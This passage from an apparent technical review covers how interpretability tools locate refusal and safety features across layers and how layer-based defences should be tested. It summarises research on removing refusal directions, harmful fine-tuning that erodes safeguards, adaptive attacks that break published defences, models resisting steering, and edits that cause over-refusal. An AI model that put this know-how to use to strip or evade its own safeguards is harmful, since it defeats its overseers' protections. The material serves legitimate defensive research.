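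The directions differ, since the joint feature turns by 53 degrees, but a change in direction doesn't prove that the layers formed the feature jointly. Lindsey and colleagues compared features before and after an MLP, and their results suggested that MLPs pass many features on along a different axis without otherwise transforming them. So layer 1 might add (−1, 3) only because it reads (5, 0).

Removing layer 0's contribution would distinguish these cases, provided that no other layer compensates for the loss. If layers 1 and 2 use other information, they still add their parts, and the final vector is (−2, 4), with a length of about 4.5. If they depend only on layer 0's contribution, the final vector is zero. The same test distinguishes joint formation from amplification when the profile rises. Three layers that each add 1 produce lengths of 1, 2 and 3 whether or not the later two depend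 on the first.

A cross-layer transcoder offers another comparison. This is the strictly causal design applied to MLPs, and *Circuit Tracing* used it to build a more interpretable replacement for the MLPs of an 18-layer model. Features read the stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

m̂(l) = W(0→l) · z(0) + W(1→l) · z(1) + … + W(l→l) · z(l)

Here z(j) holds the activations of the features that read layer j, and W(j→l) converts them into a contribution at layer l. The targets are the MLP outputs, not the running total they are added to. If MLPs write the features, a feature written once should therefore have a wide profile in a crosscoder and a narrow one in a transcoder. A feature that is wide in both is a better candidate for joint formation or amplification.

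The comparison takes a lot of compute and is only as reliable as the transcoder. A transcoder for a 32-layer model needs 32 encoders and 528 decoder matrices, and Barez and colleagues put the compute for Gemma-2-9B at about 3,800 GPU-hours. They also report that replacing all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with reconstructions preserved the model's top prediction on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for one prompt by adding correction terms and holding the attention patterns fixed, but then the transcoder doesn't explain how attention moved the information.

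### Objectives that favour wide features

Some of the width may come from the way researchers train these dictionaries. Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 at each of 16 layers. The crosscoder loss above penalizes the sum of the lengths, so this feature's penalty is 16, the same as the total for 16 separate single-layer features. An alternative penalty uses the square root of the sum of squares. The wide feature's penalty is then only 4, while the total for the separate features is still 16, so merging them during training reduces the penalty.

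Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, and recommend the alternative only when finding layer-specific features doesn't matter. So a lower penalty for merging features across layers can't explain the wide profiles they found. The dictionary's limited size still created some pressure to merge, because each merger frees a feature for another use.

The cross-layer transcoder loss that Barez and colleagues give does use the square root, but it also passes the result through tanh, a function that levels off at 1. Once a feature is strongly active, writing to more layers adds almost nothing to the penalty, which can produce shortcuts. Suppose that feature A at layer 3 triggers feature B at layer 10, and an MLP at layer 20 responds to B. The transcoder could let A write directly to layer 20 and avoid the penalty for activating another feature there. A would then have a wide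 profile, and that path would leave out layer 10's part in the process. Lindsey and colleagues warn more generally that such descriptions probably differ from the model's causal structure.

Counts of active features at each layer can also reflect the training method. Some dictionaries keep a fixed number of features active at every layer, so equal counts are no evidence that the layers contribute equally. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) instead pools candidate features from all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which lets the number of active features vary with depth.

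Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question the profiles themselves. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models and calculated two versions of

coherence = Σ q(l) / largest q(l)

The value is 1 if everything depends on one layer and 8 if all eight layers count equally. In the first version, q(l) is the length of the decoder vector. In the second, it is the average relative change in the feature's activation when the researchers zero layer l's state in the crosscoder's input. For Pythia-410M, the first version averaged more than 7 and the second about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders mostly fail to learn features that span layers.

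That conclusion is too strong, because the first version measures where the feature can be reconstructed, while the second measures which layers the encoder relies on to detect it. If the residual stream carries a feature through all eight layers, the encoder can detect it by reading only one. A weakly causal crosscoder reads only one layer by design, so it would always score 1 on the second measure, however long the feature persisted. Neither measure shows which layers of the model produced the feature.

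Their remedy, the factorized masked crosscoder, makes two changes. It builds each feature's weights at different layers from a shared set of factors, and it hides each layer's state at random during training while requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. A feature that relies on a single layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden. The first change alone didn't raise the second coherence measure, but adding 5% masking roughly doubled it. The model was the same throughout, so the increase came from changing the training objective.

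Features that drew on many layers tended to be more meaningful. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature that responds to American states and cities scored 6.9, while one that responds to digits scored 1.0. But drawing on more layers also had a drawback. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, when the researchers used features from Gemma-2-2B for six text classification tasks.

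| Dictionary | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Single-layer autoencoder | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 51.2 |
| Factorized, no masking | 81.9 |
| Factorized, 5% masking | 73.0 |

Masking lowered the score in all four models, so the dictionary that drew on more layers was not the best at detecting a concept. These figures come from one training run per variant, and Demou and colleagues did not test the full depth of any model.

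Repeating the training matters because dictionaries vary from run to run. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) retrained a transcoder with another random seed and looked for features that reappeared. Of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those also lined up with a single MLP neuron. These were single-layer transcoders, so the result doesn't show that wide features are unstable. But an engineer should check that a wide profile reappears in a second run before using it to choose a layer.

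### Refusal, toxicity and the choice of a layer

Work on safety features has so far relied more on cross-layer transcoders than on crosscoders. *CRaFT* (2026) uses a cross-layer transcoder to select features involved in refusal, because the transcoder's decoders show how an early feature affects later MLP outputs. A single-layer dictionary would show only that the feature was active.

Palit and colleagues traced a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The probe's average score rose most steeply at layer 22, so a layer scan based on that score would select that layer. But across the concepts they studied, the features feeding the probes included a shared core that appeared early and persisted through the network. The steep rise may therefore mark where earlier contributions add up rather than where the model first detects toxic text. The score is also a raw dot product with the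 residual stream, so growth in the stream's norm may account for part of the rise.

When several layers carry a feature, an engineer building a monitor that only reads the model's state can choose among those layers on other grounds, such as the rate of false alarms. The monitor still needs a probe fitted at the layer it reads, because the feature's direction changes from layer to layer.

Steering also requires the feature's direction at the layer where the vector is added. In the jointly built example, an engineer who takes the vector (5, 0) from layer 0 and adds it after layer 2 pushes the state 3 units along the feature's direction there, not 5. A crosscoder avoids this error by supplying a separate decoder vector for each layer, but its profile doesn't show whether later layers will respond to the vector.

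The profile is least useful for deciding which weights to protect. A harmfulness feature can be fully present at layer 15 even if layer 0 wrote it, and freezing layer 15 would then protect none of the weights that compute it.

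## Intervening at several layers or at all of them

If several layers contribute to refusal, changing one of them may have little visible effect. That is a reason to intervene at many layers at once, but doing so makes the total strength of the intervention harder to control and its results harder to interpret.

### A threshold can hide every layer

Suppose that ten layers each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 5. The intact model scores 10, and removing any one layer leaves 9, so the model still refuses. A researcher who removes one layer at a time and records the refusal rate gets a flat curve, and might conclude that none of the layers matters. But removing any five layers lowers the score to 5, and the model stops refusing. There are 252 such sets of five. Any six layers are also enough to produce refusal, so two research teams could each find a sufficient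 set of six with only two layers in common.

The curve is flat partly because it plots the refusal rate. The score would have shown a drop of 1 for every layer. A continuous measure such as the score helps less if the remaining layers change their output when one is removed.

### Layers that compensate for each other

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters. While the model completed 1,209 factual statements, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred next word. In one example, disabling the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more than usual. The model had been trained without dropout, which disables random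 parts of a network during training, so it had not learned to compensate by training with parts disabled.

Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also responded by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted the word was removed. In the middle of the network, this weaker suppression and the extra output from other attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributes 10 points directly might lower the final score by only 3. The extra attention output suggests a backup, but the weaker suppression is negative feedback, which doesn't require any other layer to do the missing layer's job. For removals at layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLPs. A small effect from removing a layer is therefore poor evidence that a substitute exists.

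A layer often partly counteracts the one before it, even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of them, a layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of what had been removed, especially early in the network.

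This opposition is selective. Suppose the next layer responds to a small push Δ along some direction by adding λΔ, which leaves

(1 + λ)Δ

in the residual stream. Along the main directions of the preceding layer's output, λ clustered around −1, where nothing of the push survives, and around 0.5, where it grows by half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such corrections could explain why steering often needs very strong vectors. They tested layers' own outputs and not steering vectors, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, adding a vector at several layers could replace what an intermediate layer cancels, but choosing a direction that the next layer reinforces might work as well.

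There is also evidence of compensation in refusal itself. In *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that refusal depends on in two chat models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 77 of the 110 features they identified were inactive on the harmful requests they were supposed to affect. Including these inactive features in the test still changed whether the model refused, even though suppressing an inactive feature should have no effect. The researchers conclude that these features switch on when earlier ones are suppressed. Some may instead normally become active only while the model writes its answer. Either way, a list of the features active when the model reads a request would leave out some that help it refuse.

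### Different weights that produce the same refusals

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) looked for redundancy in the weights. They made four chat models refuse more harmful requests by setting selected rows of their weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one number in the output of an attention or MLP matrix. They tried two attribution methods for selecting rows, both of which estimate how much each row influences the choice between refusing and complying. Of all the rows that either method ranked in its top 1%, only 3–6% were ranked there by both. Yet zeroing either method's selection raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. One method favoured early layers in that model and the other favoured late ones, so edits at quite different depths had similar results.

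The choice of layers was not enough by itself. As a control, the researchers zeroed as many rows in each layer as the selection that favoured late layers had, but picked the rows at random. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused.

| Kind of request | Selected rows | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Crime | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Adult content | 0.50 | 0.04 |
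| Medical | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Legal | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The medical and legal results required zeroing about 10% of the rows, which ruined the model's general ability. For the other categories, the comparison shows that listing the layers an edit targets can leave out most of what makes the edit work.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a redundant subspace, though they don't claim that any of their sets is necessary. The small overlap between the sets shows that many edits are sufficient, but these edits need not act on separate refusal mechanisms. Rows in layers 5 and 25 could each weaken something that opposes the same refusal signal.

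### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also resist steering through the text it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five chat models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated one. They added the steering vector at a single layer for every generated token. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and went back to explaining probability. Llama restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered runs. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%, and there were no restarts in 7,892 runs without steering. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss answers that returned to the subject without comment.

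The model doesn't need to detect the vector to restart. Given the off-topic opening of a steered answer, the unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. With steering still on, continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction, so on-topic context accounts for only about half of the improvement.

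McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could protect a model against hostile steering but also weaken steering meant to make it safer. They didn't test steering at several layers, which might prevent some recoveries. But if a model recovers by reading its own text, its recovery doesn't depend on any one layer.

### Adding refusal at one layer, removing it at all of them

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports the best-known result on steering refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference between a model's average states on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction at just one layer made chat models refuse harmless requests. But to test whether refusal depended on the direction, they removed it at every layer, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

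The threshold example suggests why adding to the refusal score and removing from it might have different effects. Adding 6 at any one layer causes refusal, even if the other layers contribute nothing. Resetting the score to zero after the fourth layer removes 4 points, but the model still refuses because the next six layers add 6 more. The residual stream carries an addition forward, while a removal lasts only until a later layer writes in the same direction again. The kind of compensation McGrath and colleagues found could make the difference larger.

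Part of the asymmetry comes from the design of the two tests. Removing the direction everywhere shows that refusal depends on it, but not that every layer writes it or that the removal had to cover every layer. Successfully steering the model by adding the direction at one layer doesn't show that the layer normally supplies it. So neither test shows which layers produce refusal. For a defender, the result means that raising the refusal rate often doesn't require acting at many layers, but raising it only for harmful requests is difficult.

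### Steering every layer that passes a test

In-distribution steering, which Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) introduce in *In-Distribution Steering*, acts at many layers but adjusts the strength at each one. The researchers build a steering vector v(l) for each layer by contrasting prompts where the model shows the desired behaviour with prompts where it doesn't. At each token, the method then uses

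α(l) = the largest α for which D(h(l) + αv(l)) ≤ ε(l)

D is the distance from the states that go with the desired behaviour, after a compression that keeps about 40% of the variation. It gives more weight to directions in which those states vary little. The limit ε(l) is set to include 95% of the examples. If no strength brings the state within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. The limit tends to prevent vectors from piling up, because a state that earlier layers have pushed to the limit has little room left to move.

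The method steers only at layers where the vector, used as a classifier, separates the two sets of examples with an F1 score above 0.7. This tests whether the behaviour can be detected at a layer, which doesn't establish that steering there can change it. The test is also lenient, because the researchers compute the score on the same examples they used to build the vector. Steering became less effective when they raised the cut-off beyond about 0.8, which they attribute to steering being applied less often. But steering at fewer layers also reduces the total strength of the steering, so the result doesn't show that the number of layers matters in itself.

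Vogels and colleagues tested six models on seven multiple-choice datasets, covering subjects such as corrigibility and spam detection. They measured the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, with negative values where it did net harm. The adaptive method's averages for the six models ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, compared with −0.01 to 0.39 for vectors with a fixed strength of 1. It did better in every model, but the comparison wasn't at equal strength. In free-form tests on Gemma-2-2B, its coefficients averaged 0.12 to 0.33 over all layers and tokens, while those of the fixed method averaged 0.08. The advantage could come from adapting the strength, using more layers or steering more strongly overall. The free-form refusal test steered models towards answering harmful requests, so it isn't evidence that the method would work as a defence.

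### Training against disturbances at several depths

Steering at many layers changes only the runs in which someone applies it. Training can build a similar hedge into the weights. Latent adversarial training does this by alternating between an attack on the model's internal states and a correction of its weights:

minimize over weights θ [ maximum over δ of loss(θ, δ) ], with ‖δ(l)‖ ≤ ε at each chosen layer

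Here δ(l) is a disturbance added to the residual stream at layer l. The inner step looks for small disturbances that make the model behave badly, and the outer step trains the model to behave well despite them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) applies disturbances at several layers and reports that the training improved resistance to jailbreaks and could outperform a strong earlier defence with far less computation.

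A disturbance at layer 8 can change the state at layer 20 only in ways that layers 8 to 19 pass on, so a model trained only against disturbances at layer 8 might remain vulnerable to other changes at layer 20. This is the reason for training against disturbances at several layers. But a limit of ε at each of four layers can allow a combined disturbance of up to 4ε, even before later layers amplify it. If training at four layers works better than training at one, the stronger attack may be the reason. A fair test would give the single-layer attack a limit of 4ε.

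*Representation Noising* (Rosati et al., 2024) describes a defence against harmful fine-tuning that trains a model so that its states on harmful text resemble random noise throughout the network, while preserving its performance on harmless text. This is meant to leave little harmful knowledge for later fine-tuning to recover. Circuit breakers and RMU instead act on one or two target layers and leave the weights of later layers unchanged. Rosati and colleagues attribute their method's effectiveness to its depth, meaning how thoroughly it removes harmful information across all the layers. They also report settings where it fails.

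Intervening at more layers could plausibly make safeguards harder to remove, since fine-tuning can disrupt refusal in the layers above a frozen region, and knowledge left intact at one layer could help an attacker rebuild the rest. But noising every layer also changes the model more than noising one. To isolate the effect of the number of layers, researchers would need to compare noised models that have equal loss on harmful text before the attack, then measure how much fine-tuning each one withstands.

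### Comparing many layers with one

The same problem affects comparisons of steering. Suppose an engineer adds a vector of length 1 at each of eight layers, and the layers neither cancel nor amplify these additions. If all eight vectors point the same way, their sum has length 8. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the sum has length 6, and if they are all perpendicular, its length is about 2.8. Comparing the eight-layer version with a single vector of length 1 therefore partly compares steering strengths.

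Vectors taken from contrasting examples can add up even faster, because each one already includes what earlier layers contributed to the difference. If ten layers each add 1 unit to this difference, the vectors have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Adding all of them puts 55 units into the residual stream, although the two kinds of example differ by only 10 after the last layer. The engineer could instead add only each layer's increase over the previous one, for a total of 10.

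*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) sets up a comparison of three single layers, three ranges of neighbouring layers and all layers together. Every configuration uses the same set of strengths, but in a 36-layer model, a given strength is applied to one vector, four vectors or 36, so a strength that is mild at one layer may break the output when applied at all of them. It would be fairer to compare the best result each configuration achieves for a given loss of quality.

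The available results don't consistently favour either approach. *Where to Steer* (2026) chooses layers separately for each input and applies the vectors in order, so that later ones act on states already changed by earlier ones. Using the two or three layers predicted to work best often worked better than using one, but the result depended on the behaviour and on how the researchers built the vectors. With one way of building them, a single layer worked better. The multi-layer method W2S-Multi scored higher than TopoSteer on the desired traits but also generally had higher perplexity, so its advantage may partly reflect a stronger intervention.

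*First-Order Steering* (2026) computes vectors for all layers together and reports that this avoids degrading the output, but the benefit of steering at all layers depended on the model. The paper also proposes an effective layer count, which equals K when the total vector length is divided equally among K layers and the other layers get none. If the effective count is 3 when steering at 32 layers, most of the intervention is concentrated in a few layers. Reporting this count alongside the total length would help distinguish an intervention spread across many layers from one strong vector with many small additions.

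An engineer can measure the total size of an intervention as the length of the sum of its vectors, but this ignores the growth of the residual stream's norm across layers. The engineer may therefore prefer to divide each vector's length by the norm of the state at its layer and add up the results. This second measure treats vectors that cancel each other the same as vectors that reinforce each other. The case for a multi-layer method is stronger if it performs better whichever measure is held fixed.

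### Coherence, over-refusal and lost information

Too much total strength can damage the text before it produces the intended behaviour. Vogels and colleagues found that MERA, a rival method that also adjusts its strength, sometimes reduced Gemma-2-2B's answers to repeated fragments. They attribute this to strong interventions accumulating over layers and tokens. The average coefficient can't fully explain the damage, because MERA's average was 0.28 in both the refusal test and a test of short-term thinking, yet perplexity was 18.1 in the first and 3.9 in the second. Coefficients from different tasks multiply vectors of different lengths, so they are poor predictors of collapse without those lengths.

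Over-refusal can be severe even when an ordinary check shows little of it. The edits that Eswar and colleagues selected for hate and crime in Llama-3.1-8B made the model refuse at most 8% of matched harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests more easily mistaken for harmful ones, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% across the attribution-based edits. The hate and crime edits also cut accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. Because these edits involved many layers, the figures don't show which layers caused the damage.

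The main drawback of intervening at every layer is that it doesn't show which layers matter. If steering at all 32 layers works, one layer may have produced nearly all of the effect, or each may have contributed a little. Leaving out one layer at a time won't necessarily distinguish these cases, because the remaining layers may still exceed a threshold or compensate for the missing one. Leaving out progressively larger groups, while keeping the total strength the same, is more informative. An engineer who only wants protection may not need to know which layers matter at first, but will need to know when the model starts refusing harmless requests and someone has to decide which part of the intervention to weaken.

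## Testing a layer choice before relying on it

A recommendation such as "intervene at layer 14, because the model computes safety there" combines the claim that the intervention protects the model with the claim that it works because of what layer 14 does. Either claim can be true without the other, so they need different tests.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues propose five checks, based on how the defences they tested had failed.

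| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defence | Assuming that a defence will stop people who know how it works because it stopped people who didn't |
| Report the range over which it holds | Generalizing from one amount of harmful data or one way of training |
| Score harmless prompts | Counting a model that refuses everything as safe |
| Beat a matched null | Crediting the chosen layer or direction with an effect that a comparable change would also have had |
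| Give the defender something observable | Relying on a defence that can fail without any sign |

The range of fine-tuning setups tested matters even when nobody is trying to defeat the defence. One repair, which removed the two largest components of a harmful weight update, initially restored 99% of Llama-3.1-8B's original refusal rate. When Lee and colleagues let the fine-tuning change more of the weight matrices, the repair restored 74%, and when they also trained for longer, it restored 35%. An attack designed around the repair reduced the restored share to zero.

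Another repair projected the harmful update onto the directions in which alignment had changed the base model, which also made the update smaller. As a control, Lee and colleagues shrank the update by the same amount without changing its direction. Against ordinary attacks, projection restored refusal to 0.80–0.96, while shrinking restored it to only 0.28–0.78. Against the two attacks designed around the first repair, projection and shrinking had the same results, at 0.92–0.98. The alignment directions therefore seemed to help against some attacks but not others, which a comparison on only one kind of attack would have missed.

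An observable is something the defender can measure in use that shows whether the defence is still working. Lee and colleagues built a detector for failed repairs and set it to raise false alarms on about 5% of harmless fine-tunes. It caught only 3 of 14 failures, and 10 of the 11 it missed came from ordinary fine-tuning. Similarly, knowing that a layer freeze tolerates 5% harmful data is useful only to a provider who can estimate how much of a customer's data is harmful.

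*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests stricter versions of two of these checks. It recommends leaving the steering on during tasks that the model already gets at least 95% right, to see whether accuracy collapses, and comparing the vector with a direct change to the output scores. If raising the score of "Sorry" works as well as steering at layer 14, the result can be explained without reference to layer 14.

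### An attacker who knows the defence

The first check is an adaptive attack, an idea from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely fixed, knowing all its details. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) justifies assuming that the attacker knows the defence with Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Hiding the layer number would give especially little protection, since an attacker facing a 32-layer model has only 32 layers to try.

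A fixed set of jailbreak prompts is a much easier test than attacks designed to get around the defence. People usually write the fixed prompts without the defence in mind, so a high score shows only that the defence stops attacks that weren't designed to beat it. Choosing the layer that scores best on those prompts also fits the defence to them.

Even a test with an adaptive attack can be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. They conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated, because the attack has to suit the defence. They also found that complicated defences often depended on only one or two components, which an attack could target. A defence that acts at a single layer has such a component by design. Nasr,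 Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated twelve defences for language models, including circuit breakers, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

If an adaptive attack fails, a better one may still exist, so evaluators should list the attacks they tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends scoring each input by the most successful attack on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. Averaging their success rates suggests that the defence holds on 90% of prompts, but it holds against both attacks on only 80%.

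The attacker also decides how long to keep fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against harmful fine-tuning on four models. They kept the attack the same but ran it for longer, measuring harmfulness at 21 points. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Measuring at a single stopping point would have hidden both the erosion and these exceptions. For a frozen band of layers, the equivalent test would plot refusal against the number of harmful examples and the length of training.

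A provider concerned only with accidental contamination doesn't need to test against an adaptive attacker, as long as it doesn't advertise the result as security against hostile customers.

### The whole curve, and repeated runs

None of the five checks shows that the layer was well chosen. To test that, an engineer should choose the layer on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the layer that scores best out of many usually does worse on new prompts. The engineer should also report results for the other layers, including scores on harmless prompts at each layer.

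*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) follows much of this procedure. The researchers chose a layer for each model with a small preliminary scan, used it for the main tests, then published a wider scan. For one steering method in Llama-3.1-8B, they had chosen layer 16, but the wider scan showed that layer 8 gave a better initial balance between blocking attacks and avoiding over-refusal. They also found that the choice of layer affected how well the protection survived harmless fine-tuning, and that they couldn't predict this from scores measured before the fine-tuning. Anyone who expects users to fine-tune the model should therefore compare layers again after fine-tuning.

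Testing neighbouring layers can also show that a choice is fragile. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence against attacks developed on other models and favours applying it at a relative depth of 0.50 in the 32-layer Mistral-7B. Applying it one or two layers lower made the model unusable. Applying it at late layers caused few unnecessary refusals but let many attacks through, so testing only on harmless prompts would have led to a poor choice of layer. The paper attributes this pattern to a boundary between layers that encode safety and layers that generate content. That is possible, but training at the lower layers may also have failed because of the particular settings used. Repeating the training with other settings would help distinguish the two explanations.

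A layer choice should also survive changes that ought to make no difference. Barez and colleagues list random seeds, small changes of settings and paraphrased prompts. For circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as producing a behaviour, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) proposes repeating the search on at least 100 resampled versions of the data and comparing the results in pairs:

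overlap = components in both results / components in either result

It suggests an average overlap above 0.8 as a preliminary standard for calling a circuit stable. This is fairly strict when applied to layers. If one search selects layers 12 to 16 and another selects 13 to 17, they share four of the six layers selected, an overlap of 0.67. A shift of one layer may not matter for a defence whose curve is flat there, but it does matter for a claim about exactly where the band begins.

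### One layer against several

It is also useful to compare intervening at one layer with intervening at several, keeping the total strength equal. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on steering towards honesty, fixing the total length of the steering vectors and varying only how they divided it among the layers. In the two models they tested this way, a bell-shaped distribution over depth worked better than an even one, a random one or a band around the best single layer.

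They also compared the bell-shaped distribution with steering at one layer, but this comparison is less controlled because they tuned the two methods separately. The table shows honesty scores as percentages.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell-shaped distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

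A result from one model is a poor basis for a general rule. Someone who tested only Mistral would choose a single layer, while someone who tested only Qwen would conclude that single-layer steering does harm. The scores are probably a little too high, because they include the quarter of the questions that the researchers used for tuning. *First-Order Steering* found a similar split between models for other behaviours. Steering all layers instead of one raised the average success rate from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model.

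A comparison between interventions can be unfair even when their total strength is equal. In Gemma-2-9B, removing selected features at layer 20 seemed to change behaviour with less total disturbance than a steering vector applied at every layer. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) restricted the vector to layer 20 as well, and the advantage disappeared. To compare either layers or methods, an evaluator should keep the other the same.

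### A worked evaluation

As a hypothetical example, suppose an engineer steers a 32-layer model towards refusal at layer 14 whenever a detector fires. The engineer chose the layer using separate data and now tests it on 400 new jailbreak prompts. As a matched control, the engineer repeats the test with steering at layer 24, keeping the type of steering, the detector and the strength relative to the residual stream the same.

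| Steering | Attacks blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 35% |
| Layer 14 | 380 | 95% |
| Layers 12, 13, 15 and 16, one at a time | 372–384 | 93–96% |
| Layer 24 (matched control) | 376 | 94% |

The defended model blocks far more of these attacks than the undefended one. The neighbouring layers' scores show that layer 14 isn't uniquely good, but they would still fit a claim about a band around layer 14. The control layer undermines that claim, because it is ten layers higher and works about as well.

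To judge whether 95% and 94% are really different, the engineer should compare the layers prompt by prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose 12 attacks fail only against layer 14's defence and 8 fail only against layer 24's. The difference is then 4 prompts out of 400, or 1 percentage point, and its standard error is

√(12 + 8 − 4²/400) / 400 = 0.011

This gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to 3.2 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 1.1. If the model samples its answers at random, averaging several answers to each prompt can reduce the noise further. In an example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows averaging reducing the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to 1–2.

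An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two layers are equally good, because a small test often produces one even when the layers differ. The engineer needs to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, as is also done in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If the limit is 5 points either way, the whole interval falls inside it, and the engineer can treat the layers as equivalent for blocking these attacks. With only 100 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would run from −3.4 to 5.4, which goes past the limit, so the test would be inconclusive.

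The engineer can still use layer 14, and it might even be the better choice, for instance if steering there makes the model refuse 3% of harmless prompts and steering at layer 24 makes it refuse 12%. But the 95% score no longer supports the claim that the defence works because the model computes safety at layer 14. The score doesn't disprove the claim either, since layer 14 could supply the normal refusal signal while a vector at layer 24 produces refusals through a different mechanism. A control below layer 14 would also be useful, because layer 24 receives layer 14's output. Lee and colleagues called their freezing result in Yi-1.5-9B uninterpretable when the matched control also worked.

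Now suppose the control, steering at layer 24, blocks 160 attacks, or 40%, and the other results stay the same. The 55-point gap between the two layers is far too large to be chance. Steering at layer 24 barely improves on the undefended model, so the success at layer 14 depends on more than steering some layer at this relative strength. The choice of layer matters for this vector, model and set of attacks.

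The control might still have failed because the engineer built a poor vector for layer 24, a problem that also distorted Wang and Veitch's first comparison of attention heads. They found that edits to fewer heads benefited from a higher learning rate, and used one twenty times as high for a single head as for all heads. Identical settings can therefore put some locations at a disadvantage. The engineer should tune the vector and strength for layer 24 on the validation data, with as much effort as for layer 14. If the control then rises to 94%, the original gap came from the tuning.

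If it stays at 40%, layer 14 is better than layer 24 for this kind of steering, but the model may still compute refusal elsewhere. Layer 24 has fewer layers above it to respond to the vector, and that alone could produce the gap. To find out whether layer 14 normally supplies the refusal signal, the engineer would have to remove or patch only what that layer adds. They would also have to fine-tune the model with the layer frozen before claiming that freezing it protects refusal, and test against an attacker who knows about both the detector and the vector before claiming security.
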